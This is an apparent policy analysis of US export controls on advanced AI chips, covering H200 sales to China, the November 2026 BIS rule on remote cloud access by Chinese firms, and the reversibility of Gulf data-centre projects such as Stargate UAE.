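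If the aim is to prevent a particular use, such as running a model that helps with cyberattacks, the ban works much more slowly. The 200,000 chips can do as much in the fourth year as in the first, and may do more because better software speeds up existing hardware. Nvidia said that software alone had more than doubled Blackwell's performance since its launch. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation.

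The doubling rate is probably too high for many tasks. Nvidia's comparison used less precise arithmetic on the new chip than on the old one, which makes calculations faster but doesn't suit every training method. In the same August call, the company put the GB300's energy efficiency gain over Hopper at ten times in one passage and fifty times in another. If chips improved by only 50% a year, an American company would need about 59,000 new chips after three years to match the old stock, instead of 25,000.

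The ban can also keep old chips in use for longer. An American data centre with limited electricity might replace its H200s early, since newer chips do more work per watt. A Chinese owner who can't legally buy the newer chips would keep the H200s running and repair them. Scarcity can far outweigh age, as the price of H200 servers in China rose threefold over a year in which the chips fell further behind the newest models.

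### Selling now and cutting off later

Supporters of exports can argue from option value because officials can stop future sales. Officials who are unsure how dangerous the sales are can allow them now, earn revenue and keep Chinese developers using American hardware and software, then impose a ban if the danger turns out to be serious. In the worked example at the start, a government that could undo even a fifth of the harm did slightly better by opening access than by waiting.

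Huang has long made the commercial part of this case. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He told the senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. Selling China the H200 but not newer chips fits that principle.

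The best evidence for the argument is the speed of the April 2025 ban. With no grace period, the government cut off a product that had brought in $4.6 billion that quarter, even though the previous administration had approved it. Sales since then have also been small. China received a few billion dollars' worth of H200s in 2026, while Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products worldwide in a single quarter.

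However, a later ban stops only future sales. Suppose the government plans to allow 100,000 chips a year for four years but stops after the first. A quarter of the planned total is in China for good. An open threat to stop sales also gives Chinese companies a reason to stockpile, and if they buy two years' worth in the first year, the share rises to half.

There are signs of such behaviour, but none is conclusive. Nvidia had expected to sell about $7 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban and $8 billion in the next, but rapid growth in AI could explain those figures without any fear of a ban. The orders for RTX PRO cards are twice the likely world supply, but a shortage could explain that. Hundreds of thousands of H200s have accumulated in Hong Kong, but Beijing held them up, so the size of the stock does not show how many the buyers wanted in reserve.

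The government could cap sales to limit stockpiling, or ban chips without warning as it did in 2025. A low cap reduces revenue and makes sales less effective at keeping customers on American products. A sudden ban leaves the supplier with goods it may be unable to sell elsewhere, which can be expensive, as it was when Nvidia wrote down its H20 chips. Any company selling under these conditions will want a higher price or a smaller commitment.

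Officials would also need to see the danger early. If chips arrive at a steady rate and last five years, half the stock will still be running two and a half years after a ban. A government that wanted to halve the number of chips available for some military use by 2030 would have to stop sales by the middle of 2027, probably before it knew whether the use would materialise. If it waited for clear evidence of harm, most of the relevant chips would already be installed. Even removing them all afterwards would do little about a model already trained on them, because the weights would remain.

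Sales also give Nvidia a reason to oppose the next ban. By August 2025, weeks after the government began reviewing H20 licences, Nvidia was asking it to approve Blackwell chips for China. Huang also lobbied before the H200 decision. According to Fortune (2025), he estimated that China could become a market worth $50 billion a year. If it did, Nvidia would have far more to lose from a ban than it does now.

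But lobbying did not prevent the April 2025 ban, and by December 2026 politicians in both parties were pressing for tighter controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, as saying that if advanced chips were going to China, officials should lock the door and throw away the key, a metaphor that rejects keeping the choice open. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security.

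The immediate gain from selling is also smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it can't make enough chips for its existing customers and expects the shortage to last at least until early 2028. It also said that the H200 sales to China lowered its profit margins. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia loses little profit by not selling to China, and the main economic reason to sell is to keep a place in the market for later.

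### Whether bans speed up Chinese chips

Opponents of the bans reply that refusing to sell is irreversible too. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy domestic chips instead, which gives Chinese manufacturers revenue to improve their products and experience with demanding customers. If the United States later lifts the bans, it may face a stronger Chinese chip industry that the bans helped to build.

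Nvidia's loss of sales partly supports them. In August 2025 Fortune wrote that Chinese competitors were catching up, and Kress cited their growing strength when the H20 orders did not arrive. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips has effectively disappeared. Beijing also continued to prefer domestic inference chips after Washington reopened sales. Lifting a ban does not remove the risk of relying on a supplier whose product might become illegal again next year.

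However, four years after the first controls in 2022, Chinese companies were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers and ordering millions of weaker Nvidia cards. Reuters reports that Chinese alternatives still can't match the H200's capabilities. Kwon attributes part of the gap to restrictions on the equipment needed to make advanced chips. A ban on chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, but the equipment controls limit how much they can produce.

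Nobody can observe how good Chinese chips would have been without the bans. Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology for its own reasons, and might have protected its chipmakers even if Nvidia had been free to sell everything. Its response to the H200 suggests this. When the United States allowed sales of the chip, which was better than anything made in China, Beijing let in enough to help with training and kept out the rest.

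That choice weakens the argument that selling chips slows Chinese substitutes, at least while Beijing controls how many chips enter. American sales then go mainly to the companies that most need foreign hardware, and domestic manufacturers keep the other customers. The choice also makes a later cut-off less effective. If Chinese chips eventually become good enough for training as well, Washington will still be able to stop H200 sales, but Chinese developers will have another supplier ready.

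## Chinese companies renting American chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. American law allowed this for years, but since 19 November 2026, data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have needed an American licence. The American government can end a rental far more easily than it can undo a sale, because nobody has to bring a chip back from China. Restoring the rental later may be harder, because the data centre's operator may have found another customer by then.

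### Why renting looks easier to reverse than selling

The operator keeps the chips and controls the accounts through which customers use them. Cloud providers already measure each customer's use to bill for it. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that providers could in principle reduce or revoke access in real time. Nvidia has no such control over a chip it has sold. Its software can show which country some of its newer chips are in, but Nvidia says the software can't switch them off.

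Beijing also has less influence over whether rentals resume than over whether chip imports do. It held up H200s in Hong Kong by withholding import approval, but rented chips stay abroad and need no such approval. If Washington lifted its restrictions, a Chinese developer would need only an operator with free capacity, unless Beijing told its companies not to rent.

Renting grew partly because export law treated it more leniently than buying. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. The same subsidiary could rent identical chips there without one. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing allowed this, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley. BIS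 could have attached conditions about renters when it licensed chip exports to foreign data centres, but Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, says it had historically chosen not to.

### Long contracts

Much of the computing power in Southeast Asia's new data centres will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, according to Tan. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science.

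A long contract can't stop a government from ending the service, but it increases the losses if that happens. The operator pays for the building and the chips at the start and relies on years of rent to recover the money. If a five-year contract with equal annual payments ends after the first year, the operator has received a fifth of what it expected. Its government may then object. Large American cloud companies could also suffer if the Southeast Asian market shrank, since they are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

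How much the operator loses depends on whether it can find another customer. While the chip shortage lasts, it could probably rent the chips out again quickly, but in a glut it would be left with debt and idle machines.

A provider that finds a new customer loses less money from the cut-off but makes it harder to reverse. If the Japanese provider lost Tencent and signed a five-year contract with another company, Tencent could not get those chips back even if the United States repealed the rule a year later. It would have to outbid other customers or wait for new capacity.

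### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A few days before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which let the agency skip the usual public comment period before the rule took effect. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

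The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main licence requirements. Under one, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China "significant" computing power. The same applies to customers from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. The requirement covers data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

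Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of a chip's computing power. The January 2026 rule that opened H200 sales to China covers chips rated below 21,000 units each, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Reaching the threshold would take more than 570 such chips. B200s are more powerful, so Tencent's 15,000 would total at least 26 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips at least four times.

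The other requirement depends on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

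American companies are exempt only from the destination requirement. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if it plans to serve local customers, but it needs one to rent thousands of them to Tencent there. Tencent's Japanese provider faces only the customer requirement, because Japan is not one of the five countries. An Indonesian data centre that serves INF Tech faces both requirements, unless it has an American parent.

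BIS also used the rule to repeal the January 2025 rule on chips and closed model weights, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce the earlier rule.

### Chips already installed and contracts already signed

The rule applies to chips already in data centres, and the time it allows depends on what the operator was doing when it took effect.

| Situation | Licence needed | Time allowed |
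|---|---|---|
| A data centre already gave Chinese companies access above the threshold | To continue the service | 90 days, until 17 February 2027 |
| A data centre with installed chips starts doing so later | Before the service starts | None |
| An exporter knows that new chips will go to such a data centre | Before shipment | None, except 30 days for some chips already on their way |

An operator that continues an existing service without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions", so the main penalty is the loss of future supplies. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand with American chips, but a weaker one to a company that has filled its data centre and has no such plans. BIS could still punish the second company in other ways, such as adding it to the Entity List of foreign companies that face special export restrictions.

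The 90-day provision makes no exception for contracts signed before November. It applies to operators that wish to continue "providing these services", so an operator with six years left on a contract still needs a licence. An operator that had signed a contract but not yet begun the service doesn't get the 90 days. If an order was only partly delivered, the installed chips could therefore run until February, while the rest couldn't be used until the operator had a licence.

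Ninety days is about 5% of a five-year contract. Operators also have to obtain a licence within that time, so one that applies in December and is refused in late January has only a few weeks to close the service. BIS's early decisions will matter more to Chinese renters than the text of the rule, because BIS could also approve most applications and let the rentals continue without changing the rule.

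### First reactions and the Remote Access Security Act

Some of the first comments concerned who had written the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's report. This could affect a later reversal, because the Treasury and the National Security Council may expect a say before BIS relaxes the rule.

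The law firm Morrison Foerster disputes how secure the rule's assertions are about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, calling them "contestable". It also advises operators to consider keeping the computing power they provide to Chinese customers separate from the rest, and suggests that the industry comment on the threshold. Wiley, another law firm, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

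Chinese companies can probably still rent American chips inside the United States, because the new rule concerns chips exported to overseas data centres. Selling chips to an American company for domestic use is not an export, so BIS has had little power over who rents them afterwards. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory. If they can no longer rent abroad, some may rent in the United States despite that risk.

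The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by extending export-control law to remote access, wherever the chips are. BIS could then require cloud providers to check who their customers are, and could seek civil and criminal penalties against those that broke the rules. The act would not itself cut anyone off. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised version. In May 2026 Tan said it had support from both parties but faced resistance from industry groups and foreign governments.

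### Whether a cut-off would hold

An operator can close an account in minutes, but it has to know whose account it is. Tan notes that shell companies can hide who owns a customer and virtual private networks can disguise where it is. American government auditors have found that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware, so cloud providers would have to do most of the checking.

A customer could also divide its work among several data centres to stay below the threshold. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted said regulators might need a threshold ten times lower if a company could split a sensitive task across ten clusters. But with a lower threshold, regulators would have to monitor many more researchers and ordinary businesses.

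The November rule partly deals with this by counting linked data centres as one. Data centres are "linked" if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single system. To stay below the threshold, INF Tech would have to spread its 2,300 chips over at least five unlinked sites. That would make it harder to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would matter much less for inference (running finished models), since separate sites can handle different users' requests. The rule may therefore restrict training more effectively than inference.

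Washington can't judge the effect of a cut-off only by counting closed accounts, because some customers who lose access will look for chips elsewhere. Tang and Tran expect tighter cloud rules to push companies towards buying less advanced chips, using smugglers or renting from providers outside American control. More H200 sales to China, by contrast, could reduce demand for renting, because owning chips can be cheaper and leaves a company less exposed to policy changes.

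### Can Washington use this lever only once?

Tan presents, without fully endorsing, an option-value argument for waiting to cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips. On this view, the administration "can pull this lever only once". A sudden loss of rented chips would slow Chinese AI quickly, so officials should save that power until Chinese AI becomes more threatening, because using it too early would gain them little. Tan also thinks the United States will eventually need some limits on cloud access if it continues to restrict China's AI development.

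The argument assumes that a cut-off would give Beijing another reason to speed up production of its own chips, so that a second cut-off would do less damage. Tang and Tran similarly warn that controls may shorten the dependence that makes them effective. This is plausible over five or ten years, but building a chip industry is slow. If Washington restored access after six months and withdrew it again a year later, Chinese developers would probably still need American chips.

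Tan says that American leverage is already shrinking, even without a cut-off, because Beijing requires companies to use more domestic chips. Suppose the damage a cut-off could do falls by 20% a year if Washington waits, and by 40% a year after it has used one. After two years, a first cut-off would have 64% of its original force, while a second would have 36%, a little over half as much as the first. But waiting would still have weakened the cut-off by more than a third, and Washington would have had no restriction in place in the meantime.

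Lost trust is a better reason to expect the first cut-off to have the most effect. Chinese companies would hardly have signed five-to-seven-year contracts if they had expected to lose access soon. After a cut-off, they would probably sign shorter contracts, spread their work over more countries and try harder to own their chips. Operators in Southeast Asia might also switch to Chinese hardware to avoid American paperwork, although Tan notes that Chinese suppliers currently have few chips to export.

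Customers sometimes return to a supplier they distrust, however. Chinese companies avoided Nvidia's weakened cards in 2025 but ordered them in huge numbers a year later, when computing power was scarce. A company renting chips may do the same if it has no good alternative, and a second cut-off would then hurt it again.

The argument also overlooks that licences let the US restrict rentals in steps. BIS can refuse Tencent and approve a smaller company, or offer Beijing approvals in exchange for a concession and later stop granting them. Stopping every rental at once would leave the US with no rentals to threaten to withhold, but these smaller steps would not.

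The United States could use one earlier control a second time. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on its lists. China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, though Tan says that American tariffs contributed to that decision. The two governments then agreed to a one-year truce, under which BIS suspended the new rule until 9 November 2026, unless it extended the suspension, instead of repealing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS could therefore bring the rule back without writing a new one.

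But in exchange for suspending that rule, the United States mainly secured continued access to minerals that China had just restricted. China learned that its restrictions could make the United States retreat, and it can use them again. The United States could impose a second cut-off, but China might respond faster and more harshly than it did to the first.

A cut-off could also deprive the United States of intelligence. American law lets agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese developers who rent from those providers may reveal something about their progress. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. Once lost, it would be hard to recover, because developers who had moved their work to Chinese chips would have little reason to bring it back within reach of American agencies.

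The evidence suggests that Washington could cut off rentals more than once, but each cut-off would probably achieve less than the last, and the first would do the most to change how Chinese companies plan. The November rule may already have had some of that effect, even though BIS has not yet refused any existing customer, because every company negotiating a long rental now knows that a licence requirement may block it.

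### The models that remain

According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest large language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A developer that has finished training can copy the weights to its own machines and run the model there, on Chinese chips if they are good enough. Closing its rental account after that does not affect the model. The developer also keeps its data and code, and its engineers keep what they learned.

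A cut-off can still prevent a developer from training its next model, or interrupt training already under way. The 90-day allowance weakens this effect by giving existing customers time to finish. In 90 days, Tencent's 15,000 chips could do as much work as 2,300 similar chips in about 19 months. A developer that can't finish in time can usually save the partly trained model and continue elsewhere.

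The advice to hold the cut-off in reserve has a serious problem, because officials would most likely learn that a Chinese model was dangerous by seeing what it could do, after the developer had trained it. Waiting makes sense if officials can recognise the danger early, or if they are more worried about later models than about the first one to alarm them.

Renting chips to Chinese companies is still more reversible than selling them, because a smaller share of the harm, in the terms of the worked example, remains after a cut-off. A company that rented keeps the models it has trained, while one that bought can also use the chips to train more models. But if officials are worried about one finished model, it makes no difference whether its developer bought or rented the chips.

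## Building American-equipped data centres in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, with American chips and a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States. By December 2026 builders had finished two buildings, which can supply 200 megawatts of computing, or 4% of the plan. The two governments can still cancel, shrink or move the other 96%. But the finished buildings and their power supply will stay where they are, and Washington can't make the UAE send back chips that have already arrived.

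### Who is building, and how much exists

Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster, is the first phase of a data centre project led by the AI company G42. G42 is building the cluster for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to operate. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the cost of this phase at $30 billion. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States.

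Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings are entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal operation. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna was preparing to hand over a separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

The United States has approved chip exports to the Gulf in batches. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements (Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025)). The wider agreement with the UAE permits up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

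It is unclear how many of G42's chips have arrived. Its chief executive said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW into service. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports Humain's estimate that 84 MW will power about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would use a little over half the capacity of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi.

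Saudi Arabia has spread its plans over more sites. Humain belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, with the oil company Aramco holding 49%, and plans more than 6 GW of capacity. It already serves customers from a Saudi site using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*. In September 2026, Humain and its partner DataVolt were building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of Humain's latest Nvidia order is for an unnamed American customer.

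Humain is building its power supply well ahead of its computers. In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. If the United States stopped licensing chips, Saudi Arabia would be left with grid capacity for forty times as many computers as the chip loan covers, although factories or homes could use some of it.

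### What is fixed and what can move

| Part of a data centre | Can it move? | Time to build, move or change | Usual life | Cost in the Gulf projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | No | About 19 months for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi | Decades for buildings, 15 to 20 years for cooling | About $10 million per MW |
| Grid connection | No | Often several years | 30 to 40 years | About $0.4 million per MW |
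| Servers and chips | Yes | Weeks, if a powered site is ready | About 5 or 6 years | At least $12 million per MW |
| Workloads | Yes | Minutes to months | Depends on the customer | Mostly engineers' time |
| Ownership and contracts | Yes | Months | Depends on the terms | Mostly legal and financing costs |

The lifetimes and moving times are industry rules of thumb. The 19 months run from the ground-breaking in May 2025 to the end of construction. The building cost comes from a 100 MW site in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the site's construction contract at $1 billion. The grid and chip costs come from Humain's loans, which may not cover the full price of either.

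Stargate UAE's budget works out at $30 million per MW. If its buildings cost about as much as Riyadh's, two thirds of the money will go on chips and other equipment, most of which is in principle removable. The buildings and power lines cost less but last much longer. The UAE will still have those it finished in 2026 in 2032, when most of the first chips will need replacing. A government has a natural opportunity to reconsider its location policy every five or six years, when the operator has to order new chips for the same building.

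The owner may need an American licence to move the chips to a third country, because American export rules cover re-exports as well as exports. The owner also needs an empty data centre with enough electricity and suitable cooling. At Humain's ratio of power to chips, 35,000 chips need about 109 MW, and building a new data centre of that size could easily take more than a year. If no such space is available, the chips will sit unused and lose value.

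Workloads are easier to move than data centres, since a developer can move even a half-finished training run to another country. But a ministry may have to keep its data inside the UAE, and a service for users in the Gulf will respond more slowly if it runs in Virginia.

### How the war changed the plan

Building in the Gulf exposes data centres to military attack. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times. In September, after about six months of repairs and rerouting, Amazon's status page still listed disrupted cloud services in the region. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that has been attacked.

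Emirati officials then began to revise the plans for the campus. Four people told Reuters the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Some of it may go underground, and officials are considering tunnels in the northern mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase is to stay where it is, with extra protection against drones and missiles. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision.

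This is an example of option value. The UAE learned about a danger after it had committed to 1 GW, but it can still use that knowledge for the other 4 GW because it had not yet built them. Had it built the whole campus at once, it could only have added defences. Dispersal will cost money because each new site needs its own grid connection and guards, and it will give American officials more places to inspect.

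The war has not stopped the projects. الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in a Saudi business newspaper, says that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued after the companies took steps to protect their workers, and that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors.

### Washington's powers at each stage

The US government decides on a foreign data centre in stages. It signs an agreement, licenses chips, lets them leave the country and then influences how the owner runs them. Its powers shrink as the project advances.

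| Stage | What Washington can still do | What it can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Refuse licences, or ask for more in return | Very little, apart from some lost trust |
| Licence | Approve chips in batches, attach conditions, set an expiry date | Money the host has spent on land, power and buildings |
| Shipment | Stop the chips that have not yet left | Chips already delivered |
| Operation | Withhold new chips, spare parts and software updates, or order American operators to stop | Models already trained, and skills that local staff have learned |

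G42's first licence shows how much control officials keep by approving chips in phases. It covered 7% of the chips that the agreement allows the UAE in a single year, so officials could watch how G42 handled them before approving more. The State Department was still using this control in spring 2026, when it promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

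In July 2026 BIS gave up much of its licensing control over advanced chip exports to the Gulf. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, lets the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence or a limit on quantity. Other buyers in the UAE still need licences, as do buyers in Saudi Arabia, which BIS did not move into the same favoured group as the UAE.

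A licence exemption removes officials' chance to object before an export. Licences for G42 had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quotes a former Commerce Department official as saying that there would no longer be room for debate within the administration. BIS can still punish exporters who ignore signs of a forbidden use, and its November 2026 rule limits rentals by Chinese companies.

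The exemption is legally easy to reverse. It took effect on the day BIS released it, without a public comment period, and BIS could withdraw it the same way. Approval for G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define that phrase. The two companies could also apply to stay on the list, and the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

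When an approval has an expiry date, official delay can hurt the company that holds it. If G42 does not change its ownership in time, it will need officials to act, just as Anthropic did during the Fable 5 suspension. The American companies' approvals have no expiry date. But the expiry stops only new deliveries, so G42 has a reason to stockpile before April, as Chinese buyers do before a ban.

### Control over a running data centre

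Once the chips are running, Washington can use monitoring to check whether the owner is breaking the terms. G42 keeps its licensed chips under a set of security and compliance rules it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. These rules follow Commerce Department guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. An American official told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let Washington check who was using the company's clusters. After a March meeting, the State Department said only that G42 and its partners were exploring such a system, so it may not have been running when BIS granted the exemption in July.

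Washington could slowly reduce a data centre's capacity by withholding spare parts. If, for example, 5% of the chips failed each year and the owner couldn't replace them, 95% would still work after one year and 77% after five. The owner could slow the decline by using parts from broken servers to repair others. Cutting off software updates would make it harder to run new models efficiently and to fix security flaws, but the chips would keep running on the software already installed.

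Having American companies operate the data centres gives Washington a much faster form of control. If it ordered OpenAI and Oracle to stop work at Stargate UAE, they could close accounts and delete OpenAI's models from the servers within hours. The UAE could respond by barring their staff from the site or cutting the power. Either side alone can stop the data centre, but they need each other to keep it running as planned. If they stopped cooperating entirely, the UAE would have the chips, and G42's engineers could probably run open-weight models on them. But the UAE would lose OpenAI's best models and any hope of getting more American chips.

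### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to settle where such data centres could go before companies built them. In January 2025 it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy as many chips as they wanted, while China and other "countries of concern" could buy none. Most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle group, where the standard cap for each country was the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027.

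Companies that passed a security review could exceed the cap. A local company such as G42 could apply for up to about 320,000 H100s over two years. An approved American cloud company had no fixed limit on chips, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and the close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

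These percentages would have made a campus like Abu Dhabi's hard to fill. If electricity is a fair guide to computing power, the American companies using Stargate UAE would together have needed at least 14 GW of capacity worldwide to keep 1 GW in the UAE within 7% of their total, and about 71 GW to fill the full 5 GW campus. The rule's supporters wanted this result because they wanted the largest clusters to stay under American or allied law, where Washington could protect the models and decide who used the chips. Critics in industry and in the middle group replied that the caps would insult friendly governments and send them to Chinese suppliers.

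Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and on 15 May President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the campus. BIS also promised a replacement, but its head told Congress in July 2026 that none was coming, Morgan Lewis reports. BIS formally repealed the rule in November. The administration had meanwhile shifted from limiting exports to promoting them, with an American AI Exports Program for packages of chips, software and models.

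### What the withdrawal allowed

The Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee argue that dropping the rule let the UAE receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before, and that the country can now build some of the world's most powerful AI supercomputers. Advanced chips sent there still needed a licence under an older rule, which BIS enforced until the July 2026 exemption. But dropping the newer rule removed a limit on how much officials could approve, and they then chose to approve a large amount.

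The data centres built so far may not exceed what the Diffusion Rule would have permitted. By the performance rating that regulators use, a GB300 is about two and a half to four times as powerful as an H100, so G42's 35,000 chips are equivalent to between 88,000 and 140,000 H100s. That is above the country's standard cap but well within the limit for a local company that had passed the security review. If BIS had approved G42, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could have opened under the rule.

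The 500,000 chips a year in the 2025 agreement would equal well over a million H100s. That is far more than G42 could have received under the old rule, though American companies could have taken some under their own limits. Most of these chips have not been shipped, and the buildings for them do not exist. A new rule could therefore still prevent most of what the old one was meant to prevent, if BIS issued it before the later phases opened.

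How much a late rule could recover also depends on its form. Suppose an American cloud company has 40 units of computing power at home and 60 abroad, and a new rule requires half to be at home. The company can comply by adding 20 units in the United States, without moving any servers. But if the UAE already has 200,000 chips and Washington sets a cap of 50,000, the country can comply only by giving up 150,000 chips or waiting for them to wear out. A country cap is therefore much less effective once the chips have arrived, while a requirement to keep a share of computing power at home can still work years later.

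Some commitments would already be difficult to reverse. Investors and Emirati planners have sized a power supply for a much bigger campus, which at full capacity would use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). American companies have signed contracts expecting chips to arrive, and the UAE has given up Chinese partners in exchange. If Washington restored the caps, the UAE could reasonably say it had kept its side of the bargain and ask for something in return.

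### Who gains leverage once the site exists

Supporters say the exports give Washington leverage, because a country that runs on American chips will keep needing new ones and will make concessions to get them. G42's history is good evidence for this. It removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, and Microsoft received a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. G42 then agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 could keep its access to chips after April 2027.

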